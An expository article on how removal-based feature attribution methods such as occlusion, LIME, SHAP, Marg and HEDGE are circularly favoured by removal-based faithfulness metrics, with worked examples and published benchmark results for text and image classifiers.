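# Circular evaluation of input feature attributions: when removal-based explanations are scored by removal

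## How attributions are made and how they are scored

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to one output of a machine learning model. In image classification, the parts are pixels or patches, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the picture. In text classification, the parts are words or fragments of words, called tokens. Developers and auditors use attributions to learn what a model relies on. For example, a skin cancer detector may respond to surgical markings on the skin (Zhou and Shah, 2022, *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*), and an attribution with its highest scores on the ink would reveal this.

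Attributions can be wrong, so researchers score them. Many attribution methods remove parts of the input and record how the output changes, and most scoring methods do the same. Such an evaluation is circular to the extent that it repeats the measurement used to produce the explanation, and an attribution method may then score well because it resembles the test.

### Why no true attribution is available

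Let $f$ be the model and let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$ be an input with $L$ features. The output $f(x)$ is a single number, typically the probability of the predicted class. An attribution is a vector $e = (e_1, \dots, e_L)$ in which $e_i$ is the score of feature $x_i$.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that there are no "perfect" scores to check such a vector against. Zhou and Shah explain that people want an explanation because they do not know how the model reasons, so they have no record of its reasoning to compare the explanation with. The question "how much did this word matter" also has several meanings, so someone has to decide what counts as the absence of a word and which reference output to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that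 no attribution method is free of such assumptions. These choices make a difference in practice. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical orderings, 0 no relation).

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues against evaluating attributions by asking people whether they look right. It separates faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful could mislead, for example, a judge who sees it alongside a model's forecast of reoffending. Human raters cannot detect the problem, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need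 the explanation. The same objection applies to scoring attributions against words that annotators have marked as the correct evidence. Those marks record what a model ought to use, but an explanation also has to account for wrong predictions.

Improving people's decisions doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation.

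Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make a similar point in *RISE* with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly from the road, a faithful heatmap marks the road, but a comparison with a hand-drawn box around the car counts this as an error. Covert and Lee (2022), in the lecture slides *Evaluating XAI*, describe such comparisons as a joint test of the model and the explanation, since a poor result may come from either.

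Gevaert and colleagues discuss two alternatives to human judgement. One is to require that a method satisfy certain axioms, for example that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output on a blank one. This is not enough, because methods that satisfy the same axioms can still explain the same prediction differently. The other is to change the input and measure how the model's output changes, as removal scores do. These scores are still proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because different proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

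### Six attribution methods and one small model

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how the common methods differ. It reads three words, A, B and C. It outputs 0.2, plus 0.6 if A or B is present, plus 0.1 if C is present. If both A and B are present the 0.6 still counts once, so the two words behave like "great" and "superb" in a film review, where either is enough. There are eight combinations of words:

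| Words present | A, B, C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A | B | C | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

**Occlusion**, or leave-one-out, removes one feature at a time and scores it by how much the output falls. Removing A leaves the output at 0.9, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Removing C lowers the output to 0.8, so C scores 0.1. The words A and B account for most of the output but score 0, because either one is enough to maintain it when the other is removed.

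**SHAP** gives each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory equal to the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added to an empty input. Three words can be added in six orders. A adds 0.6 in the three orders where it comes before B, and nothing in the other three, because B has already added the 0.6. A therefore scores 0.3 on average, and by symmetry so does B. C adds 0.1 in every order, so it scores 0.1. The scores sum to 0.7, the full output of 0.9 minus the empty output of 0.2. Long inputs have too many subsets to try them all, so practical versions sample them.

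**LIME** removes random subsets of the features, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to samples close to the original input. The coefficients are the scores. With all eight combinations weighted equally for simplicity, the coefficient of A is the mean output with A minus the mean output without it, or 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.3. B also gets 0.3, and C gets 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.1.

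The remaining three methods use derivatives, which require inputs that vary continuously. Neural networks for text meet this requirement because they represent each word as a vector of numbers. For the small model, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), with

$$f = 0.2 + 0.6\,(a + b - ab) + 0.1\,c .$$

This formula reproduces all eight outputs in the table. Others would do so too, and would give different derivatives.

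The **gradient** method scores each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, or by the derivative's absolute value. For A the derivative is $0.6(1-b)$, which is 0 when B is fully present. B also scores 0, and C scores 0.1. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the input. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, caution that it shows what would make an image more or less like a car, rather than which parts of the image indicate a car.

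**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. All three values are 1 here, so the scores stay at 0, 0 and 0.1.

**Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as all zeros, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. At a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, the derivative for A is $0.6(1-t)$. This averages 0.3 over the line, so the scores are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. They match the Shapley values in this example, but they don't always.

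| Method | A | B | C | Queries the model with parts of the input removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | No, but fades the whole input towards a reference |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes, one part at a time |
| LIME (equal weights) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes, random subsets |
| SHAP | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes, many subsets |

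The last column follows a distinction that *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) develops in detail. The paper identifies 26 methods that simulate feature removal, including occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the outputs they produce. Three choices specify each method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure (such as a predicted probability or the loss), and how to condense the measurements into scores. In the three-word example, occlusion and SHAP differ only in how they condense the measurements, and this difference moves A from the bottom of the list to the top.

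Integrated gradients is a borderline case of a removal-based method. It evaluates the model away from the actual input and needs a reference, but it moves all the features toward that reference together and never removes one while leaving the others intact.

### What takes the place of a removed feature

Most models need a value in every input position, so removing a feature usually means replacing it. The removal rule is the choice of what to put there. Papers also call it the baseline, the imputation or the perturbation strategy. In the simplest case one fixes a reference value for each feature, and the output for a subset $S$ of kept features is

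$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}),$$

where the features in $S$ keep their own values and the rest take the reference values $r$. With $r = 0$ this is the rule in occlusion and RISE. LIME for images commonly uses grey. Covert and colleagues also list blurring, filling the gap with the output of a generative model, and averaging the prediction over values drawn from data. Blurring is only an approximate form of removal, since large shapes such as mountains survive it.

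To remove a word from text, Zhou and Shah delete it. Other researchers replace it with a placeholder token, set its vector to zero, or have a language model propose a replacement. Several of these methods create off-distribution inputs, unlike anything in the training data, which is itself a source of error.

The problem does not appear in the three-word model because its definition includes the outputs for missing words. A real classifier's definition does not include them, so each removal rule produces its own version of the table of eight outputs, and possibly different occlusion scores and Shapley values.

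### Deletion, insertion and the areas they define

In 2015, Samek and colleagues proposed judging a heatmap by perturbing image regions in the heatmap's ranked order and tracking the classifier's output. If the top-ranked regions matter to the classifier, its output should drop early.

Petsiuk and colleagues built on this idea in 2018 with two measurements. A deletion curve plots the output as pixels are removed from the full image, most important first. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly, so the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts from an emptied image and plots the output as pixels are restored in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

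Insertion and deletion used different removal rules. Insertion started with a blurred copy of the image and restored the original pixels. On a plain canvas, the classifier might classify an oval patch of pixels as a balloon, and blurring reduces such sharp edges. Blurring also gave higher insertion scores for all methods. Deletion replaced pixels with a constant value instead, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. These choices are sensible, but they mean that a heatmap's deletion score is defined only relative to a removal rule.

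Research on text uses closely related scores under other names. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators have marked the evidence for each answer, defines comprehensiveness as the fall in the model's output when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency as the fall when only those words are kept. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the removed words influenced the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, since the selected words then nearly reproduce the original output by themselves. It is negative when the model is more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text.

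These definitions presuppose a selection, whereas an attribution supplies a ranking. One has to cut the ranking somewhere, or average over several cuts. DeYoung and colleagues average over cuts at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens. Zhou and Shah average over every cut from 0 to $L$ features:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\right]$$

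$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(\hat{x}^{(l)})\right]$$

Here $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ is the input without its $l$ highest-ranked features, and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ is the input with only those $l$ features. Averaged comprehensiveness, also called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average gap between the original output $f(x)$ and the deletion curve. The average height of the deletion curve is therefore $f(x)$ minus the AOPC, so for a given input, with the same cuts and removal rule, a low area under the curve is equivalent to a high area over it. Both formulas use only the order of the features, so doubling the top feature's score doesn't change either result.

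### The two scores disagree on three words

The Shapley values give the order A, B, C, with the tie between A and B broken alphabetically. Removing nothing leaves the output at 0.9. Removing A leaves it at 0.9, because B is still there. Removing A and B lowers it to 0.3, and removing everything lowers it to 0.2. The falls from 0.9 are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.7, and comprehensiveness is their mean, 1.3 / 4 = 0.325.

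Sufficiency starts from the empty input and adds words. The output is 0.2 with no words, 0.8 with A, 0.8 with A and B, and 0.9 with all three. The gaps to 0.9 are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and sufficiency is the mean gap, 0.9 / 4 = 0.225.

| Order | Falls when removing 0, 1, 2, 3 words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Gaps when keeping 0, 1, 2, 3 words | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
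| A, B, C | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7 | **0.325** | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.225 |
| A, C, B | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0 | **0.200** |
| C, A, B | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.7, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.325 |

Swapping A and B changes neither score, so these rows cover all six possible orders, and none is best on both. Comprehensiveness is best for A, B, C, because the output collapses only once both synonyms are gone, and this order removes them soonest. Sufficiency is best for A, C, B, because once A is present, C adds 0.1 and B adds nothing.

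The conflict arises because keeping the $l$ highest-ranked features is the same operation as removing the $L - l$ lowest-ranked ones, as Gevaert and colleagues note for images. With a single removal rule, the sufficiency of an order therefore equals the comprehensiveness of the reversed order. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, connects the two scores in its catalogue of explanation metrics to whether the highlighted features are necessary for the output and whether they are sufficient for it. When features A and B are redundant, neither is necessary while the other is present, but either one alone is nearly sufficient.

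*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the original image and so tests the model close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image far away. In its tests of the image classifier MobileNetV2 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, sharply concentrated heatmaps tended to do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. A method can therefore rank high on one metric and low on the other for the same model.

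Jacovi and Goldberg write that tests of this kind assume the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. A and B violate it, and such pairs are common in real text.

### When the method and the score make the same measurement

A random ranking would get an expected 0.25 on both scores, the average over all six orders. The SHAP ranking, A, B, C, beats this on both. Occlusion also works by removal, but it ranks C first and ties A with B, so it gets 0.225 for comprehensiveness and 0.325 for sufficiency, both worse than random. Occlusion removes one word at a time and puts it back, while the two scores remove or add words cumulatively. Removal-based methods evidently differ in how closely they resemble the scores.

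One of the removal scores that Zhou and Shah review takes the fall in output when each word alone is removed and computes the rank correlation between these falls and the attributions. Occlusion defines its attributions as exactly these falls, so if the score uses the same removal rule, the correlation is a perfect 1, whatever the model has learned. In the three-word example, the attributions 0, 0, 0.1 match the falls 0, 0, 0.1 and get the highest possible score, although the same attributions did worse than random earlier. Other removal scores, which DFKI also catalogues, remove random groups of features and compare the change in output with the sum of the attributions of the removed features.

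Published comparisons seldom contain so complete an overlap, but a partial one is common. In the 2019 baseline results of DeYoung and colleagues, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On five of the seven, the evidence that annotators had marked agreed better with attention weights, the weights with which the model itself combines its tokens. For film reviews, with a classifier built on the language model BERT, the figures were as follows:

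| Ranking of tokens | Agreement with human evidence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, and higher is better. DeYoung and colleagues consider the results consistent with earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful. That may well be correct, but LIME produced its ranking by perturbing the text and recording the output, which is very nearly how comprehensiveness is computed. Attention weights had no such advantage. We cannot tell from the table alone how much of LIME's lead comes from explaining the classifier better and how much comes from LIME's similarity to the test.

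Covert and colleagues raise the general concern that removal metrics mirror the way removal-based methods generate explanations, so an apparently neutral metric may favour methods that share its removal rule. This advantage could be fair if a feature's importance to a model simply means that the output changes when the feature is removed, since these methods measure that change directly. But the test must also use the removal rule that the user of the explanation cares about, and the model's behaviour on inputs with missing parts must be informative about its behaviour on whole ones. The score itself doesn't establish either of these last two conditions.

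## Three text methods, each best under its own removal rule

Changing the removal rule can show how much a ranking of methods depends on their similarity to the test. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021, published at ACL 2022), Ju, Zhang and colleagues did this with three attribution methods for text, and each came first under the rule most like its own. They also argue that such results are to be expected.

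### A removal score is itself an attribution method

Ju and colleagues compute AOPC as the fall in output after removing the top $k$ percent of words, using a single value of $k$ instead of averaging over many. If only one word is removed, this fall equals the score that leave-one-out gives that word. AOPC is therefore also an attribution method, which scores whatever set of words it removes. Ju and colleagues conclude that the test measures the similarity between two attribution methods rather than faithfulness.

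Leave-one-out ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the output most, so no other method can beat it on a score computed by deleting one word. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) had already observed a similar effect in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*. Leave-one-out outperformed their own method when few words were deleted, and they suspected that its way of picking single keywords "matches the evaluation metrics".

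The guarantee no longer holds when more than one word is removed. Ju and colleagues removed 20 percent of the words in each sentence, rounded down, with a minimum of one. They used SST-2, a collection of film-review snippets labelled positive or negative. Its examples average about 20 tokens, so they typically removed about four words. Leave-one-out doesn't measure the effect of deleting several words together, which is why it did worse than random in the three-word example. On longer sentences, leave-one-out still has an advantage because it resembles the score, but only an experiment can measure how large that advantage is.

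Some scores overlap completely with a method at any length. Sarpong and Commey point out that when a score checks whether attributions satisfy the axiom about their sum, methods that satisfy it by construction, such as exact Shapley values, pass trivially.

### What leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE compute

**Leave-one-out** is the occlusion of the previous section, here with deletion as its removal rule, so the test closest to it is plain deletion.

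**Marg**, short for input marginalization, replaces the word instead. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, hide word $i$ and ask BERT, which can fill gaps in a sentence, how probable each vocabulary word $w$ is in that position. They then average the classifier's output over the candidates:

$$\bar{f}_i = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; f(x_{i \to w})$$

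Here $x_{-i}$ is the sentence with the gap, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the sentence with $w$ in the gap. The attribution is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of this average. To save time, Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001.

They average over replacements because classifiers tend to give lower probabilities to off-distribution inputs, which can make an unimportant word look important. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the output from 0.979 to 0.890, while replacing it with "a" lowers the output only to 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowers the output to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so this replacement hardly changes the average.

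In the same paper, Kim and colleagues introduced a score that measures the area under the deletion curve but replaces each removed word with one sampled from BERT's predictions. On 700 SST-2 sentences, Marg scored 0.497 (lower is better), compared with 0.528 for replacing words with zeros and 0.517 for replacing them with the placeholder for unknown words. Of the three methods, only Marg took its replacements from the same source as the score. The baselines did not include plain deletion.

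**HEDGE**, the method of Chen and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits a span of words where the interaction between the two parts is weakest. It scores each span $s$ by keeping it and padding all the other words:

$$\psi(s) = f_{\hat{y}}(s) - \max_{y' \neq \hat{y}} f_{y'}(s)$$

This is the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$ minus that of the most probable other class. Scores for single words come from the last level of splitting. If the three-word model outputs the probability that a review is positive, A alone scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, B also scores 0.6, and C scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Leave-one-out gave them 0, 0 and 0.1. HEDGE measures the effect of a word by itself, which is close to sufficiency, so the matching test would pad the low-ranked words.

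### The winner changes with the rule

The experiment's classifier was a version of BERT trained on SST-2, with an accuracy of 86.4 percent. Ju and colleagues first took two scores, the fall after deletion from the HEDGE paper and the area with sampled replacements from the Marg paper. They then swapped the removal rules between the two scores, and finally added two scores that pad the unimportant words.

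| Score | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deletion (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Area under curve, sampled replacements (lower is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| AOPC, sampled replacements (higher is better) | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Area under curve, deletion (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| AOPC, padding of unimportant words (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
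| Area under curve, padding of unimportant words (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

In the first four rows, leave-one-out wins with deletion and Marg wins with replacement, however one summarises the curve. The gaps between the two methods are 0.064, 0.049, 0.013 and 0.062, in row order. Ju and colleagues report no error bars, repeated runs or significance tests, although the sampled replacements would differ from run to run. The gap of 0.013, which is one of the two results that show the change of winner, could be noise.

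The padding rows are weaker evidence because they change both the token that fills the gap and which words the test removes. They therefore measure sufficiency, while the other four rows measure comprehensiveness. Ju and colleagues give no formula for the padding rows, but since higher is better in both, the numbers presumably measure the output that remains. A method that scores words by their effect in isolation should do well on these rows. HEDGE came last in each of the first four rows, whether the test deleted words or replaced them.

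Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found the same reversal between deletion and replacement independently. They compared Marg with three versions of leave-one-out that differ only in the removal rule, which isolates the effect of the rule better than a comparison of three unlike methods. Besides SST-2 they used e-SNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All the values are areas under the curve, and lower is better:

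| Task and removal rule of the score | Marg | Leave-one-out, deleting | Leave-one-out, padding | Leave-one-out, unknown-word placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, deletion | 0.473 | **0.424** | 0.437 | 0.446 |
| SST-2, BERT's top replacement | **0.492** | 0.507 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| e-SNLI, deletion | 0.391 | **0.251** | 0.280 | 0.374 |
| e-SNLI, BERT's top replacement | **0.282** | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.364 |

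Under deletion, the version that deletes words beats the other two on both tasks, and Marg comes last. Under replacement, Marg comes first, though its lead over the padding version on SST-2 is only 0.005. The same methods won on SST-2 when RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, supplied the replacement words. Pham and colleagues also tried tests outside the deletion family, such as agreement with human highlights and retraining the classifier, and found no evidence that Marg's explanations are better than those of leave-one-out.

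An earlier result from Chen and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern. They scored HEDGE and leave-one-out on SST-2 with a BERT classifier, also using AOPC with 20 percent of the words deleted, and HEDGE scored higher, 0.479 to 0.464. Ju and colleagues obtained a similar value for HEDGE, 0.466, but 0.541 for leave-one-out. The difference between the two leave-one-out scores is as large as the gap between the methods in the later paper. The classifiers were different (Chen and colleagues' was 92.4 percent accurate), and the leave-one-out baselines may have differed too, since Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as erasing a word. A matching removal rule therefore favours a method without guaranteeing it the higher score, and differences in implementation can be as large as the effect of matching.

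### The case for letting the matching method win

A defender of removal scores can accept all of these numbers. Deleting the words that leave-one-out ranked highest lowered the classifier's output by 0.541 on average, which is a fact about the classifier. If a word's importance is only the effect of removing it, the method that uses the same removal rule as the score should rank highest.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give this position a mathematical form. They show that eight common methods, including LIME, occlusion, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model $g$, in practice a linear one, to the complicated model $f$ in some neighbourhood of the input $x_0$:

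$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

The neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ is a distribution over ways $\xi$ of altering the input, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on the altered inputs. The eight methods differ only in their choice of neighbourhood and loss. For any given pair, the best explanation is by definition the one the matching method returns.

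Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in $\mathcal{G}$ could achieve over all inputs. Looking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is therefore futile, unless $f$ itself belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, in which case $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

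This answers part of the objection, because the deletion and replacement tests measure different things and can have different winners without contradiction. But the theorem doesn't predict these particular winners. Marg and HEDGE are not among the eight methods, and the proof constructs the bad neighbourhood around an input chosen to make the explanation fail, so it doesn't show whether two commonly used rules will disagree. Experiments show that they do, and for images *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also supports this with theory.

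Under this defence, a high score means only that a method estimates the effect of one kind of removal well. This is useful to someone who will remove words in that way, for instance by redacting a document before it is classified. The score also shows whether an approximation that takes little compute comes close to the effect it approximates, although a developer who wanted only the highest score could search for the best ordering directly. Ju and colleagues advise against using removal scores to compare attribution methods at all. That advice is too strong for comparisons that name the removal rule and claim nothing beyond it, but published comparisons usually claim faithfulness.

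### From a change in output to the model's reasoning

A removal score directly measures how much the output changes when these words are removed by a particular rule. Using the score as evidence that the model reasons from these words when it reads the intact sentence requires further assumptions, and each of the methods above can violate them.

Marg shows the gap most clearly. One of BERT's candidates for the hidden position is the original word. Let $q$ be the probability BERT gives it, and let $m$ be the average output over the other candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Then $\bar{f}_i = q f(x) + (1-q)m$, and the fall is

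$$f(x) - \bar{f}_i = (1-q)\,\big(f(x) - m\big).$$

A predictable word gets a score near zero however much the classifier depends on it, because BERT usually replaces it with the same word. In an example from Pham and colleagues, one sentence has people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff and the other has them preparing cars for racing. The correct answer, contradiction, depends on the balloons. BERT restores "hot" with probability 0.9997, so the fall in the classifier's probability cannot exceed 0.0003. "Air" and "balloons" also score near zero, and all three words stayed there when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer three times. Predictable words are common: BERT's first guess was the hidden word about 49 percent of the time on SST-2's sentences and 60 percent on e-SNLI.

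A method that removes several words at once and averages over likely values can make the opposite error. Covert and colleagues warn that features can then appear important even if the model does not use them. For example, a classifier might read "air" and ignore "hot". When "air" is hidden and "hot" is kept, BERT can use "hot" to restore "air", so "hot" receives credit even though the classifier ignores it. Covert and colleagues prefer other removal rules for studying how the model computes its prediction.

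Deletion avoids both problems but has others. In the three-word model, deleting A doesn't change the output because B is still there, even though the model uses A. When the output does fall, the damaged sentence may be the cause. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered their SST classifier's accuracy by 3.5 points, while LIME's samples, which lack about half the tokens, lowered it by 16.4. Some of each drop must come from missing evidence and some may come from the unnatural text, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

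Later researchers have applied the argument beyond removal. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) tests whether explanations respond to small changes in a text that fool the classifier. It avoids gradient-based attacks because they would favour gradient-based explanations, a point for which it cites Ju and colleagues. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that the creators of the M4 benchmark acknowledge a similar overlap between LIME and one of their scores. Removal scores remain the common test for attributions of language model outputs, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which proposes correcting them for how much information each method's perturbations destroy. A more modest precaution is to repeat the evaluation under a second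 removal rule, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does. Agreement between two rules makes a ranking less dependent on either, but both still measure how the output changes when parts of the input are removed.

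## Why the replacement value decides the ranking of image methods

In the text experiments, the best method changed with the removal rule, but a classifier like BERT is too complicated for anyone to work out exactly why. In a linear model, simple arithmetic explains the change. *Back to the Baseline* starts with linear models and then tests eleven removal rules on image classifiers.

### The best order in a linear model

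A linear model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, plus a constant $b$:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with a reference value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, regardless of the other features. Ordering the features from the largest drop in output to the smallest therefore gives both the lowest deletion curve and the highest insertion curve. In the three-word model, deletion and insertion had different best orders because A and B were redundant. A linear model has no such redundancy, so for a given input only the removal rule can change the best order.

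If removed features are set to zero, removing feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input gives each feature exactly this score, as do occlusion with zeros and integrated gradients starting from an all-zero input. RISE, with masks that keep each feature half the time, halves these scores and adds the same constant to each, so the order is unchanged. All four methods therefore get the best possible deletion score. The gradient alone is $w_i$, which does not depend on the feature's value and can produce a different order.

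Suppose the weights are 1 and 3, the values are 4 and 1, and $b$ is 0. The output is 7. Gradient times input scores the features 4 and 3, so it ranks feature 1 first, while the gradient scores them 1 and 3 and ranks feature 2 first. Which of them wins depends on the rule:

| What the rule does to a feature | Fall from feature 1 | Fall from feature 2 | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with 0 | 4 | 3 | 1, 2 |
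| Lowers it by 1 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 |
| Replaces it with 2 | 2 | −3 | 1, 2 |
| Raises it by 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1, 2 |

Both orders describe the model correctly. Feature 1 contributes more to the output relative to a baseline of zero, and feature 2 changes the output more when both features change by the same amount. In the third row, removing feature 2 raises the output because the replacement value is higher than the feature's own value.

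### The noise result has the wrong sign

*Back to the Baseline* contrasts replacing each removed feature with zero and adding random noise to it, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It concludes that two other methods are optimal when noise is added: Saliency (the gradient method) and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. In a linear model, both return the weights.

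The proof in the appendix doesn't support this conclusion. The noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the expected output, and the deletion area is smallest when the features with the smallest weights receive noise first. In the example, the expected output rises from 7 to 8.5 and then to 9 in the gradient's order, but from 7 to 7.5 and then to 9 in the opposite order, so saliency gets the worst possible score. The paper's claim becomes true if the replacement rule lowers every feature by the same average amount, as in the second row of the table. Noise that averages zero would leave the expected output of a linear model unchanged, so every order would score the same.

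The appendix also keeps the signs of the gradients, whereas Saliency in practice usually takes absolute values. With absolute values, a feature with weight −5 ranks above one with weight 3, although lowering the first feature by 1 raises the output by 5. Saliency is then sure to be optimal only if no weight is negative.

The noise proposition also doesn't match the paper's own experiments, where the uniform noise rule replaces the original values in the removed region with noise. For the two features, filling with an average of 0.5 gives falls of 3.5 and 1.5, so feature 1 comes first again. The proposition therefore doesn't predict which method should win under that rule. The general point still holds, because the best order in the same model differs between lowering each feature by 1 and replacing it with 0.

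### Eleven rules on ImageNet

For the deletion experiment, *Back to the Baseline* used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many such studies use as a test case. It compared more than 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The eleven removal rules fall into four groups:

- a single colour: black, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, or the average colour of the image
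- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- shuffled pixels, from the whole image or from the neighbourhood
- a scrambled spectrum, in which the rule permutes either the magnitudes or the phases of the image's frequencies

The deletion ranking changed so much between rules that the paper calls the metric unreliable for comparing attribution methods. The paper shows the rankings in charts but gives no summary number for how far they moved. A second test used a vision transformer (ViT), which splits the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. With nine rules and 6,000 explanations, the deletion ranking was as unstable as on ResNet-50.

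In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tested three methods. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. They filled the removed regions either with pixels from a random training image or with a plausible continuation of the surroundings generated by a diffusion model. They removed pixels in both orders, most important first and least important first. Removing the least important first traces the insertion curve backwards, so a high curve is good.

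| Rank | Most important first, training image | Most important first, diffusion | Least important first, training image | Least important first, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

Integrated gradients drops from first to last when the replacement changes, and returns to first when the order of removal changes too. The full experiment used 100 ImageNet images and 40 set-ups, combining five replacements, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. For six methods and a random ranking, the set-ups produced 17 different rankings for removal from the top and 23 for removal from the bottom. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone could promote almost any method by choosing the set-up in which it does best. *A Consistent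 and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also starts from the problem of conflicting rankings.

### Why insertion looks more stable

On ResNet-50, the insertion ranking in *Back to the Baseline* changed much less than the deletion ranking across the eleven rules. This is surprising because insertion depends on the rule exactly as much as deletion does in the linear model.

To explain this, the paper measures how far each intermediate image lies from the training data and marks the steps that supply 80 percent of the area under each curve. For deletion, these are a few early steps, when the image is still close to the training data, while for insertion they are steps at which the image is far from it. This is presumably because a good heatmap restores the classifier's output while most of the image is still blank. Insertion therefore favors the methods that bring the image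 close to the training data in the fewest steps, and the paper argues that these are much the same methods whatever the blank image looks like.

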